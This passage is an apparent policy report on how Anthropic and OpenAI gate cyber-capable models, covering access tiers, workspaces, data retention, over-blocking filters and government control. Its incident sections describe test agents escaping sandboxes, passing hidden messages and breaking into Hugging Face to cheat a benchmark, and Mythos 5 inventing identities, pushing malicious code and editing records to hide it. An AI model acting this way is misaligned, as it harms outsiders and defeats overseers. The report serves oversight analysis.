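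Early access gives a hospital some time to look for flaws before the public gets the model. Once the model is on general sale with filters, the hospital's security team needs a permanent tier, which gives it lasting permission to do the work that the filters block. Anthropic and OpenAI sell that permission as a continuing service, while Google presents Fairwind mainly as a way to give defenders more time.

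Microsoft is both a user and a distributor in Anthropic's programme. It was one of the first Glasswing partners, and customers of Foundry, its platform for AI models, can apply for all three of Anthropic's tiers. CX Today reports that Microsoft is also speeding up work on its own frontier models, which will compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Z.ai gave security partners a short preview of GLM‑5.3. This resembled Google's approach more than a system of tiers, because Z.ai could no longer choose the model's users once it published the parameters.

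## How are restricted tools kept apart and supervised?

Approving a company for a restricted model doesn't settle which of its people and programs should use it. A bank might have a ten-person red team, thousands of ordinary programmers and a chatbot that talks to the public, all using Claude through one account. If the whole account had the extra permissions, someone who tricked the chatbot could use them too. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore limit where an approved customer can use these permissions and monitor what happens there. Two serious incidents in July 2026 showed that they need to monitor the model as closely as the user.

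### A separate workspace

Developers manage their use of Anthropic's API through a website called Claude Console, where an organisation can divide its work into workspaces with different members. After approval, an administrator must still assign the permission to a particular workspace before it takes effect. Anthropic doesn't allow this to be the default workspace, so work left there keeps the standard filters. The permission applies only while the assigned workspace meets the programme's requirements, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*.

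The administrator then adds the people who need the advanced cyber capabilities. In the Red Team and Specialized tiers, these people must belong to the team that the organisation described in its application, and each uses one of the tier's seats. Every administrator of the organisation also uses a seat, even one who never tests anything. Red Team Access is limited to 75 seats, so a firm with five administrators can give it to 70 other people. If the firm adds one more, all its workspaces lose Red Team Access until it is back within the limit.

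Anthropic advises companies with several access tiers to keep each in its own workspace, so that someone who analyses malware doesn't also get the settings for writing exploits. Large companies on the Enterprise plan can assign access by job role instead. Access on the smaller Team plan can't be divided, so everyone gets Defense Access, and the higher tiers aren't available.

The rules for API keys are stricter still. A key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify its account. Anyone who has the key can use the account, and programmers sometimes publish one by accident. Defense Access will stop accepting its seven-day keys on 15 December, and the two higher tiers already require administrators to turn keys off in Console. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which the customer's own systems confirm a program's identity and the program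 receives a temporary credential.

If keys are replaced every seven days, one stolen at a random point in its life will work for another three and a half days on average. In July, OpenAI's agents needed only about two days to get from some exposed Hugging Face logins to administrator-level control of several groups of the company's servers. Getting rid of keys altogether is therefore a much bigger improvement than replacing them every week.

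### Work for customers

Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own code, products and systems, and its independent bug hunting. A penetration-testing firm therefore needs a second approval to use its access for clients. The firm must apply separately for each service or product, and Anthropic divides these into three types.

| Type of outside use | What the customer can do | Status in early December |
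|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work, such as a report or repaired code, after the firm's staff have reviewed it | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use a tool built on Claude, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Use any other tool, such as one that lets the customer write prompts | Not yet available |

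A scanner that checks a customer's code and reports flaws could be a constrained product. Anthropic counts it as a product even if the customer can only press a button to start it. A security chatbot would be unconstrained because its users could type anything.

Unconstrained products are probably kept closed because they would let people use the restricted settings without passing Anthropic's checks. Anthropic would have vetted the company selling the chatbot but not its customers, so a thief who could never qualify for Defense Access could get in by becoming a customer.

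In a managed service, an approved employee decides what to ask the model and reads the answer before the client gets anything. This controls the use of the model better than it controls the information the client receives. The finished report may still describe a serious flaw that the client hasn't fixed, and the client can leak it. Security firms have always had this problem, though, and the client can't ask the model to turn the report into an attack.

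Constrained products were also closed when the three-tier programme began in October, so Anthropic has already relaxed this rule once. An applicant for either open category must name a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility for the application. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its access.

### OpenAI's model names and login keys

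OpenAI separates its cyber-trained models by name. An approved developer requests "daybreak-red-latest" through the same API that other developers use and gets OpenAI's current model for that tier, which the *Daybreak Red* page lists as GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. Customers can't fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), so they can't remove its remaining refusals that way.

A company's programmers can see from the name when they are using the restricted model, but the name doesn't protect the company's login. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a small device that they connect to a computer or phone when they log in. The secret that proves their identity stays on the device, so a thief can't copy it remotely as they could a password. The key also checks that the website is genuine, as SecurityBrief explains. Codes sent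 by text message are less secure because an attacker can intercept them. OpenAI has arranged a discount on keys made by Yubico.

A secure login doesn't limit what the model does afterwards. Codex users can give the model full access to their computer or use a setting called auto-review, in which a separate automated check examines any action that needs extra permission before the model can carry it out. The check can block actions that carry a significant risk of destruction.

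OpenAI tested what models do after auto-review rejects a command. They could stop, look for a safer method, retry nearly the same command or exploit a weak setting to get around the check. GPT‑6 Astra never tried to get around the check in the test. That is encouraging, but the test used ordinary office tasks, which give a model less reason to break in than a penetration test does.

OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use auto-review but didn't make it compulsory when it introduced the Blue and Red tiers. It also advises them to keep the model away from the open internet and sensitive production systems, and to specify what it may access. Much of the separation therefore depends on the customer, as do the network limits that Anthropic requires of red teams.

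### Why Anthropic keeps records

Customers in Anthropic's verification programme must normally accept 30-day storage of their requests and answers, as Fable's users do. The rule covers all Mythos-class models, which Anthropic lists on its *Covered Models* page.

Some misuse is spread over many requests, and an automated system can find the pattern only if the earlier requests are still stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question in the hope that the filter misses one. It also mentions spying and extortion campaigns, in which each request may look harmless on its own.

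Records are even more useful for supervising approved users, because their tier permits many requests that would look suspicious from anyone else. Red teams routinely ask for exploits, so the warning sign might instead be new activity at unusual hours or attacks on companies the team has never tested before.

Such a change could mean that somebody has stolen the login. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse of AI models involved stolen or misappropriated logins belonging to business customers. It doesn't identify any of them as logins to Mythos, so these aren't confirmed cases of unauthorised access to a restricted model. But they show an obvious way to get such access, since stealing a tester's login may be much easier than passing the checks the tester passed.

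### The conflict with zero data retention

Many large companies had chosen zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no copy of what they send or receive. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the 30-day retention rule overrode those agreements. Customers that wanted the strongest Claude models had to let the provider store their data or stay with older models.

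Anthropic says that by default none of its employees can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers may look at one if an automated system flags it. This doesn't solve the problem for a bank or law firm whose legal duties restrict who may see its information. Even if nobody at Anthropic opened a file, the customer might have to rewrite contracts and notify its own clients that another company was holding their data.

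Anthropic's proposed solution, announced in September, is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The records stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems check recent activity there for signs of serious misuse or a stolen login, then send any warning directly to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic doesn't charge extra for this, but the customer's cloud provider will charge for storage.

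This works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's login, the bank's security team wants to know and is probably better placed than Anthropic to recognise the thief. It works less well if the attackers are the customer's own staff, because the warning may go to them. Red teams are also likely to trigger many false warnings, because their work involves building attacks.

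OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the data can stay on the customer's systems while OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI doesn't see the underlying conversation, but it would know that something might be wrong. That could make a dishonest customer easier to catch, as long as the signal contains enough information to act on.

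Anthropic had hoped to make its own system broadly available in the autumn, but in early December it was still telling customers to register their interest. In the meantime, it lets some organisations use the verification programme, including Mythos 5.2, for internal work without data retention. Real-time filters still check their requests, but Anthropic doesn't have the stored records it considers necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. The exception is understandable for a hospital or bank that can't legally share its data, but it leaves a gap in the supervision of Anthropic's most capable cyber model.

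### The exception for Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic's verification programme requires by default that a person review the automated warnings. Amazon Bedrock, a service for using AI models through Amazon's cloud, can store the data but doesn't yet allow this review, so ordinary Bedrock customers can't join the programme through it.

For now, only organisations that Anthropic has already excused from data retention can use the restricted settings on Bedrock. Anthropic doesn't store their conversations, so it doesn't need human review of them either, and it has fewer records to inspect than it does for other customers. Those other customers can apply through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate way to use Claude with an Amazon account, and Anthropic is working on wider access through Bedrock.

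OpenAI, by contrast, already offers GPT‑6 Cyber to approved customers through Bedrock.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

So far, these rules are mostly meant to stop the wrong person from using a model. But in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI's own researchers were testing them. Nobody had stolen a login or asked the models to attack Hugging Face.

The researchers were testing the models' ability to write exploits with ExploitGym. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters that protect its products. The models worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never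 intended to release. GPT‑5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI ran many copies of the models, called agents, on separate tasks. During training in May and June, some agents discovered how to misuse the software service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. By early July they were using the service so heavily that it crashed. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a flaw, removed the messages and resumed its work, believing it had solved the problem. Within days, the agents found another way to reach the internet and leave messages.

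The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's tasks, more than a fifth of the total, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that couldn't solve a task searched the internet for a solution and came to suspect that Hugging Face might have it.

Most of the agents already had the answers. They continued because they had read a public description of ExploitGym and thought the grading program would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

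The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and took credentials for the company's internal messaging system. Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents gained enough control to change the company's private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

In its first report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used publicly exposed logins to enter four accounts on four other services. They also took over a test environment that belonged to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Modal told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that its platform had not been compromised and that the customer had left the environment open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

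Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Willison, when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew an AI agent was involved but not which model. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the crash in July didn't understand how serious this was.

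OpenAI then restricted access to the research model, paused some of its most advanced training and built stronger barriers around its tests. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at Sol's level or above uses tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

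OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. Both results come from tests OpenAI ran after the event, when it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well these protections would work against a different kind of failure.

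### The British test reaches real people

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, the UK's AISI discovered an incident in its own tests. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, so they didn't have to escape to get online. AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber filters.

To compare two simulated networks, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. In ten of these runs, agents went beyond their task and took 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT‑5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

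In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI programming tools, to run malicious code.

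The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of one of the files opened it in a safe environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being careful. The behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. General security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on the 28th, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

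In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led Mythos 5 to conclude that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. That probably encouraged it to try other routes, but it also attacked outsiders in runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody had specifically told it not to deceive people or use the internet in this way. AISI had assumed that a model trained to behave well wouldn't need such an instruction.

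AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, and researchers must justify any exception. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checking more carefully that models can solve each task in the way AISI intends. AISI (2026) describes these changes as essential. They are meant to prevent harm even if a model behaves badly.

### Did Mythos 5 know that the people were real?

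AISI recreated the test without real targets to find out whether Mythos 5 had sincerely believed that everyone it attacked was part of a simulation, which would be less worrying. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated but gave invalid reasons. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

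This makes supervision harder, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning might see a statement that the target isn't real and treat the attack as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, although it was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. A company that uses the model on its own network should benefit if training made the newer models safer, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test might disappear in real work.

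### Supervising the model as well as the user

Anthropic had also found that its models had broken into real systems during tests, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, the earliest in January. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside testing partner had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three cases in its first search and missed the fourth. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity.

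Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to models that sometimes reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, put more emphasis on the people running the tests. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

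Identity checks would not have prevented any of these incidents. OpenAI and AISI were the kind of trusted organisations that access programmes are meant to admit, and no one used a stolen key. A workspace limited to named testers would also have let both organisations run the same experiments.

Approved customers can create some of the same conditions, for example when a red team gives a model a difficult target, reduced safeguards and a connection to a working network, then leaves it running overnight. AISI warns that a capable agent in such a privileged setting can cause harm even if its user intends none. OpenAI also acknowledges that reducing safeguards increases the risk of the model misbehaving as well as the risk of misuse.

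We can't tell from the incidents how often this will happen to customers, because the tests used unusual settings and the main model in the Hugging Face incident was never on sale. OpenAI has since trained GPT‑6 Cyber to attack only authorised targets, with good results in the company's own simulations. Still, the people running a test need to limit which systems the model can reach and be able to stop it quickly. Storing the model's conversations for 30 days would help them investigate an attack, but they can prevent the damage only if somebody notices the attack while it is happening.

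### Are these models still only for research?

Anthropic describes Mythos as its most capable model class for cybersecurity and biology research. "Research" here refers to the work customers do with the model, which Anthropic sells as part of its ordinary business. The published price for Mythos 5.2 is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and a faster version costs twice as much.

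The standard price is 68% lower than Anthropic's April price for Mythos Preview, and customers still pay no more per token than for Fable. A verified individual on the Pro plan can use Mythos with paid credits. Subscribers to the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can spend up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined.

Anthropic has also built Mythos, the restricted model, into a commercial product called Claude Security. A company can pay for Mythos's security work without necessarily prompting the model directly. This is similar in principle to a constrained product, where software between the customer and the model determines what the customer can ask for.

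OpenAI sells access to its Red models in much the same way. Approved customers use them through the ordinary API, with limits that rise as they spend more. The limit is 500,000 tokens a minute at the lowest paid level and 40 million at the highest. A large customer can therefore run far more searches for flaws than a small one with the same permission.

Selling these models isn't necessarily less safe than giving them to a few researchers for free. Defenders need reliable tools they can use every day, and paying customers leave a billing record. But a criminal group could easily afford $40 per million output tokens, so the price does little to keep attackers out. Anthropic and OpenAI also earn money from the customers they approve, which gives them a reason to approve more, even though a serious attack by an approved customer could cost the companies much more.

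Account permissions now provide the main separation. A company can use both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and its administrator can move an employee from one to the other by adding them to a workspace.

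## Who is left out, and who should decide?

An administrator can move an employee from Fable to Mythos only if Anthropic has approved the company. Most people who protect computer systems have no such approval and can use only the public models. In July, the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, described the defenders outside trusted-access programmes as "almost everyone".

### Blocked during ordinary work

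Rob T. Lee, the institute's chief AI officer and chief of research, was one of the first to complain. CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026) reports that in Lee's initial tests, Fable 5 automatically passed routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. The article, published on launch day, paraphrases Lee and doesn't give his prompts or the number of tasks, so it offers an expert's first impression that others can't check by repeating the tests.

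Longer trials had similar results. O'Connor (2026), in *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, describes weeks of using Fable with the threat researcher Thomas Roccia. Both thought it a strong model, but any request that touched even slightly on security sent them back to Opus 4.8, as did some unrelated questions. Matt Suiche, of the security start-up Tolmo, found that even asking for secure code led to a downgrade. Suiche suspected a keyword filter but, as AIChief reports, thought the strictness understandable so early on. Anthropic's first check uses the model's internal activity, not keywords, though a very cautious setting could look much like a keyword filter to a user.

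The Stack quotes Anthropic's explanation from 30 June that "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier", which supports these complaints. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree that the filters blocked a lot of harmless work, but disagree about whether the protection was worth it.

### Hugging Face's locked-out investigators

The filters did more harm in July, when Hugging Face's staff were investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 events. The team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack, identify the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They had to send the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the commercial models' filters blocked the requests. The team switched to the open-weight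 GLM‑5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had blocked its requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's later technical account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The rules Anthropic published when Fable returned to sale class log analysis and taking malware apart as benign. But Anthropic had set the filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, so either this safety margin or error could explain the refusals.

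The blogger thezvi's criticism of Hugging Face for not having applied to Anthropic's verification programme is only partly fair. In July, the programme covered Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, so approval could have reduced the blocks on Opus but not on Fable. The programme also normally required customers to let Anthropic store their data, but Hugging Face valued keeping the attack logs, and the credentials in them, on its own servers. Finally, Hugging Face would have had to apply before the attack, which lasted from 9 to 13 July, since even in October Anthropic was aiming to answer applicants within seven business days.

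OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the break-in. The SANS Institute pointed out that researchers had turned down the safeguards for a test of attacking skill, while the people cleaning up after the break-in faced full safeguards. But two different companies were responsible, since OpenAI ran the test and Anthropic's filters blocked the investigators.

People drew different conclusions from the episode. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and wanted all defenders to have powerful, unrestricted models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do, according to *Hugging Face says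 it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026).

Attackers also claim to be defenders. The Reuters journalists Soni and Singh note that in recent AI-assisted breaches, attackers got models to help by presenting the work as legitimate defense. If developers believed anyone who claimed to be investigating an incident, their filters would be much easier to evade.

### What the later changes fixed

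Anthropic has since allowed users of its public models to look for flaws in their own source code. This change largely addresses Suiche's complaint about secure coding, at least under the rules as written.

Lee's complaint and Hugging Face's are harder to settle. Anthropic warns that its public filters may still interrupt malware analysis, and *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that they "block most cyber work". Investigators who need to examine an attacker's tools are supposed to apply for Defense Access, which now includes Mythos. This is an improvement for a team that applies before an attack, but a hospital that first learns about the programme during a break-in is in much the same position as Hugging Face was.

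Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, predicted in July that most of the organisations needing help would never qualify for Mythos. Three months after her article, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Anthropic opened Mythos to individual applicants. Her prediction now looks too pessimistic about the eligibility rules, but it may still be right about how many people get access.

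### Who the rules put at a disadvantage

Individuals can get only the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, which excludes exploit development. An exploit is sometimes the best evidence that a flaw is dangerous, as Anthropic's team found with FreeBSD. The restriction, which has little to do with skill, is easiest to defend as a security measure, because a lone researcher has no employer to run background checks or secure the computer.

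Small companies can apply for Red Team Access, but established ones can more easily supply the required evidence. A firm with none of the accepted credentials must have existed for a year and employ at least two qualified testers. That route excludes new firms and one-person consultancies, however good their work. A skilled consultant could still qualify if their firm were credited with finding a security flaw, but would then have to pay for the same kinds of login and network controls as a much larger company.

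An applicant's country can also count against it, and the applicant has even less control over that. Anthropic considers whether local law could force a company to hand over its access, and Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese and Russian firms altogether. Hospitals in China and Russia still benefit when an approved company repairs software they use, but they can't use Claude to find flaws in software that only they run.

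Anthropic is cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, who might use a defensive tool for other purposes, but it doesn't ban these companies outright. A firm that protects police computers may have a good case for access, but there is no published test it can use to determine in advance whether Anthropic will agree. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw approval after granting it.

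It is hard to say how many applicants these rules affect, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many it approves or refuses. By June, Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments to its Mythos programme, but it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the programme had reached about one in a thousand. The October rules should have increased the number admitted.

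Anthropic does publish what approved users find. Its partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. A count of rejected applications by country, company size and reason would be far more useful for judging whether the programme is fair.

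### Credits and free scans

The companies have offered help to defenders who can't afford long searches for flaws. Hoodline (2026) reports an offer to American states, with California and Texas among the early participants. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a fund for open-source software.

| Offer | Value | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
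| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits | Glasswing members |
| Anthropic, support for states | $15 million | US state governments |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Organisations helping to secure open-source software |
| OpenAI, Daybreak | $1 billion in subsidised access over six months | State and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers |

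These totals are hard to compare because a credit worth $1 to the customer costs the developer less than $1 to provide. Anthropic's largest offer was for a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which could easily have paid for their own usage. Credits given to these companies can still protect other people, since the companies maintain software and services that millions use.

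Anthropic spent under $20,000 on the thousand runs that found the old OpenBSD flaw. At that price, the $35 million fund would pay for at least 1,750 searches of the same size, and Mythos has become cheaper since. But in November maintainers already had 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch, and more searches could easily add to that backlog. Anthropic has sensibly made patching one of the fund's three purposes, along with automating repairs and making projects resistant to whole classes of attack. It is starting with a small number of large grants.

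Claude credits don't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking patches. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source groups through Glasswing, compared with up to $135 million in credits from Glasswing and the new fund. The credits also bring more people onto Claude, which benefits Anthropic even if the recipients do excellent work with them.

Credits don't change a recipient's access tier, so some newer schemes provide direct help instead. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched free regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to organisations protecting power, water and transport systems. Maintainers can benefit from the scans without learning to use a restricted model. Anthropic said in the same announcement that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

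### The power to pick winners

Deciding who gets a restricted model also affects which security companies can compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. If approved companies can find flaws or build products that others can't, an AI developer's decision could matter as much to a security firm's customers as the firm's own engineers do.

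Some firms already treat approval as a credential. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in August that a security vendor had gained verified access to Anthropic's "most advanced Claude models". At the time, the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet, not Mythos, so a customer reading the announcement could easily have thought the vendor had more exclusive access than it did.

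Large firms can also make money from their access. In August, OpenAI let companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build its cyber models into security products and customer services, according to Axios. Smaller competitors without approval had to use other models or wait.

Anthropic has a more direct conflict of interest because it sells a security scanner. Claude Security began running on Mythos 5 on 21 August. Anthropic was also working with selected partners on their products, but other companies couldn't apply to build such products until some time after the three-tier programme began in October. This order may have a good safety reason, since Anthropic can supervise its own scanner more easily than another company's. But a start-up selling a rival scanner needs permission from a competitor. No public evidence shows whether commercial interests have influenced a decision.

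Both companies profit from warning about their models as well as from selling them. When a company announces that a model is too dangerous for the public, it also tells security chiefs that the model is unusually good at hacking. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* described Glasswing as a way to tie important customers to Anthropic as the company prepared to go public.

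On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the robust safeguards that wider access would need, but it released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards by then, or it may have decided that imprecise filters were acceptable if they erred towards blocking too much. Outsiders couldn't tell how much the prospect of sales had affected the timing.

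### Is the criticism fair?

The commercial motive doesn't make the warning false. British government tests and actual exploits support the claim that these models are much better at hacking than earlier ones. The company also gave up revenue, at least for nine weeks, by withholding Mythos Preview from general sale. If revenue were its only interest, it might have released the model sooner.

Several critics have a financial interest in the debate. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, SANS sells training, and Moussouris's company helps organisations manage vulnerabilities. The blog flyingpenguin noted that a June letter asking the US government to let Fable return described Anthropic's models as nothing special. It accused many of the people behind the letter of having argued the opposite nine weeks earlier, for money. These interests are a reason to check the critics' complaints,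 but the main complaint, that the filters blocked ordinary defensive work, is well supported.

Developers can also reply that somebody has to decide who gets access. No public body currently checks every penetration tester who wants a restricted model, and if developers waited for one, they would have to give access to everyone or to nobody. Anthropic's published criteria are a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, although its judgements about countries and customers remain vague. OpenAI publishes less about what evidence applicants need, and in August it allowed no appeal after a failed identity check.

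Competition also limits each developer's power. An individual whom OpenAI won't admit to Daybreak Red can apply to Anthropic for Mythos, and neither company can stop a defender from downloading GLM‑5.3. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that a group matched Fable's performance by combining several cheaper models with suitable software, which is encouraging for teams that can build such a system. Hugging Face, whose business is AI models, could switch to another during an emergency, but a reader commenting on its disclosure asked what a smaller organisation without expensive hardware was supposed to do.

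### Four possible deciders

Other institutions could take over some of the developers' work. Each would have different weaknesses, and none could control a model after people had downloaded it.

| Decider | Speed | Knowledge | Accountability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Days or weeks; can suspend an account at once | Knows the model and sees how customers use it | Mainly to owners and paying customers | Its own models |
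| Industry body | Slow to set up, then fairly quick | Knows the profession, but needs model data from developers | To its members, who may protect themselves from newcomers | Every developer that joins |
| Professional licence | Slow to earn, quick to check | Tests a person's skill and record, but not the purpose of each job | Can have published standards, hearings and expulsion | People across many employers, often within one country |
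| Government | Orders can be fast; licensing is often slow | Has intelligence about attackers, but may lack technical staff | To courts and voters, though secrecy can weaken both | All developers under its jurisdiction |

Anthropic and OpenAI support the first option by putting it into practice. Their great advantage is that they can change a filter or close an account during an attack. But they are badly placed to judge appeals against their own decisions.

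The SANS Institute has called for an open discussion of who should get access and who should decide, but it does not claim to have worked out the criteria. An industry body could check a tester's record once and let several developers use the result. It would need independent researchers and small firms on its board, because otherwise the companies that already have access could decide how hard it is for others to get it. The nearest existing effort is a jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies, but it rates failures of filters, not people.

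No one prominent in this debate advocates a professional licence, but Anthropic already uses qualifications as evidence for Red Team Access. A licence could help independent testers who are excluded from that tier, because they would keep it from job to job. It couldn't show that a network's owner had agreed to a test. It would also exclude talented self-taught people unless they could qualify through their published work.

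Among those who might decide who gets access, government has the clearest supporters. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, the policy writers who found the company programmes too limited, want the US government to lead. The government already reviews applicants for Anthropic's highest tier. Officials could prioritise work that a company might neglect, such as protecting a small water utility that will never be a valuable customer.

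Past government controls give some reason for caution. International controls on intrusion software, which Moussouris helped renegotiate, would originally have required export licences for urgent sharing during incident response. In June, the US order restricting foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline for everyone, because it couldn't check the nationality behind every request. O'Connor reports that 76 security leaders signed the letter asking the government to reverse the order, and experts warned in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that the restriction could backfire. A government can impose a bad decision on every customer at once more easily than a single developer can.

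Dividing the work of vetting users among several institutions would probably be better than giving it all to one. Developers could keep the first decision and the power to suspend an account, since both need speed. An independent body could hear appeals and check anonymised records of approvals and refusals, and governments could handle the few applicants who want to attack power grids or payment systems under test conditions. As a first step, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the number of applications they receive and their main reasons for refusing them, without waiting for a new institution.

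## What do governments control?

The US government already helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier. It went further in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in the world, three days after releasing them. The department used export law rather than a power to license new AI models, which President Trump had disclaimed in an executive order ten days earlier.

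### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several federal agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Participation is voluntary for developers. They can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as several news reports say, so the public could wait longer.

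Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that nobody can opt out of the NSA's oversight. The order requires the NSA to carry out this oversight, but it doesn't require developers to hand over unreleased models. Once a model is on sale, the NSA can presumably test it without the developer's consent.

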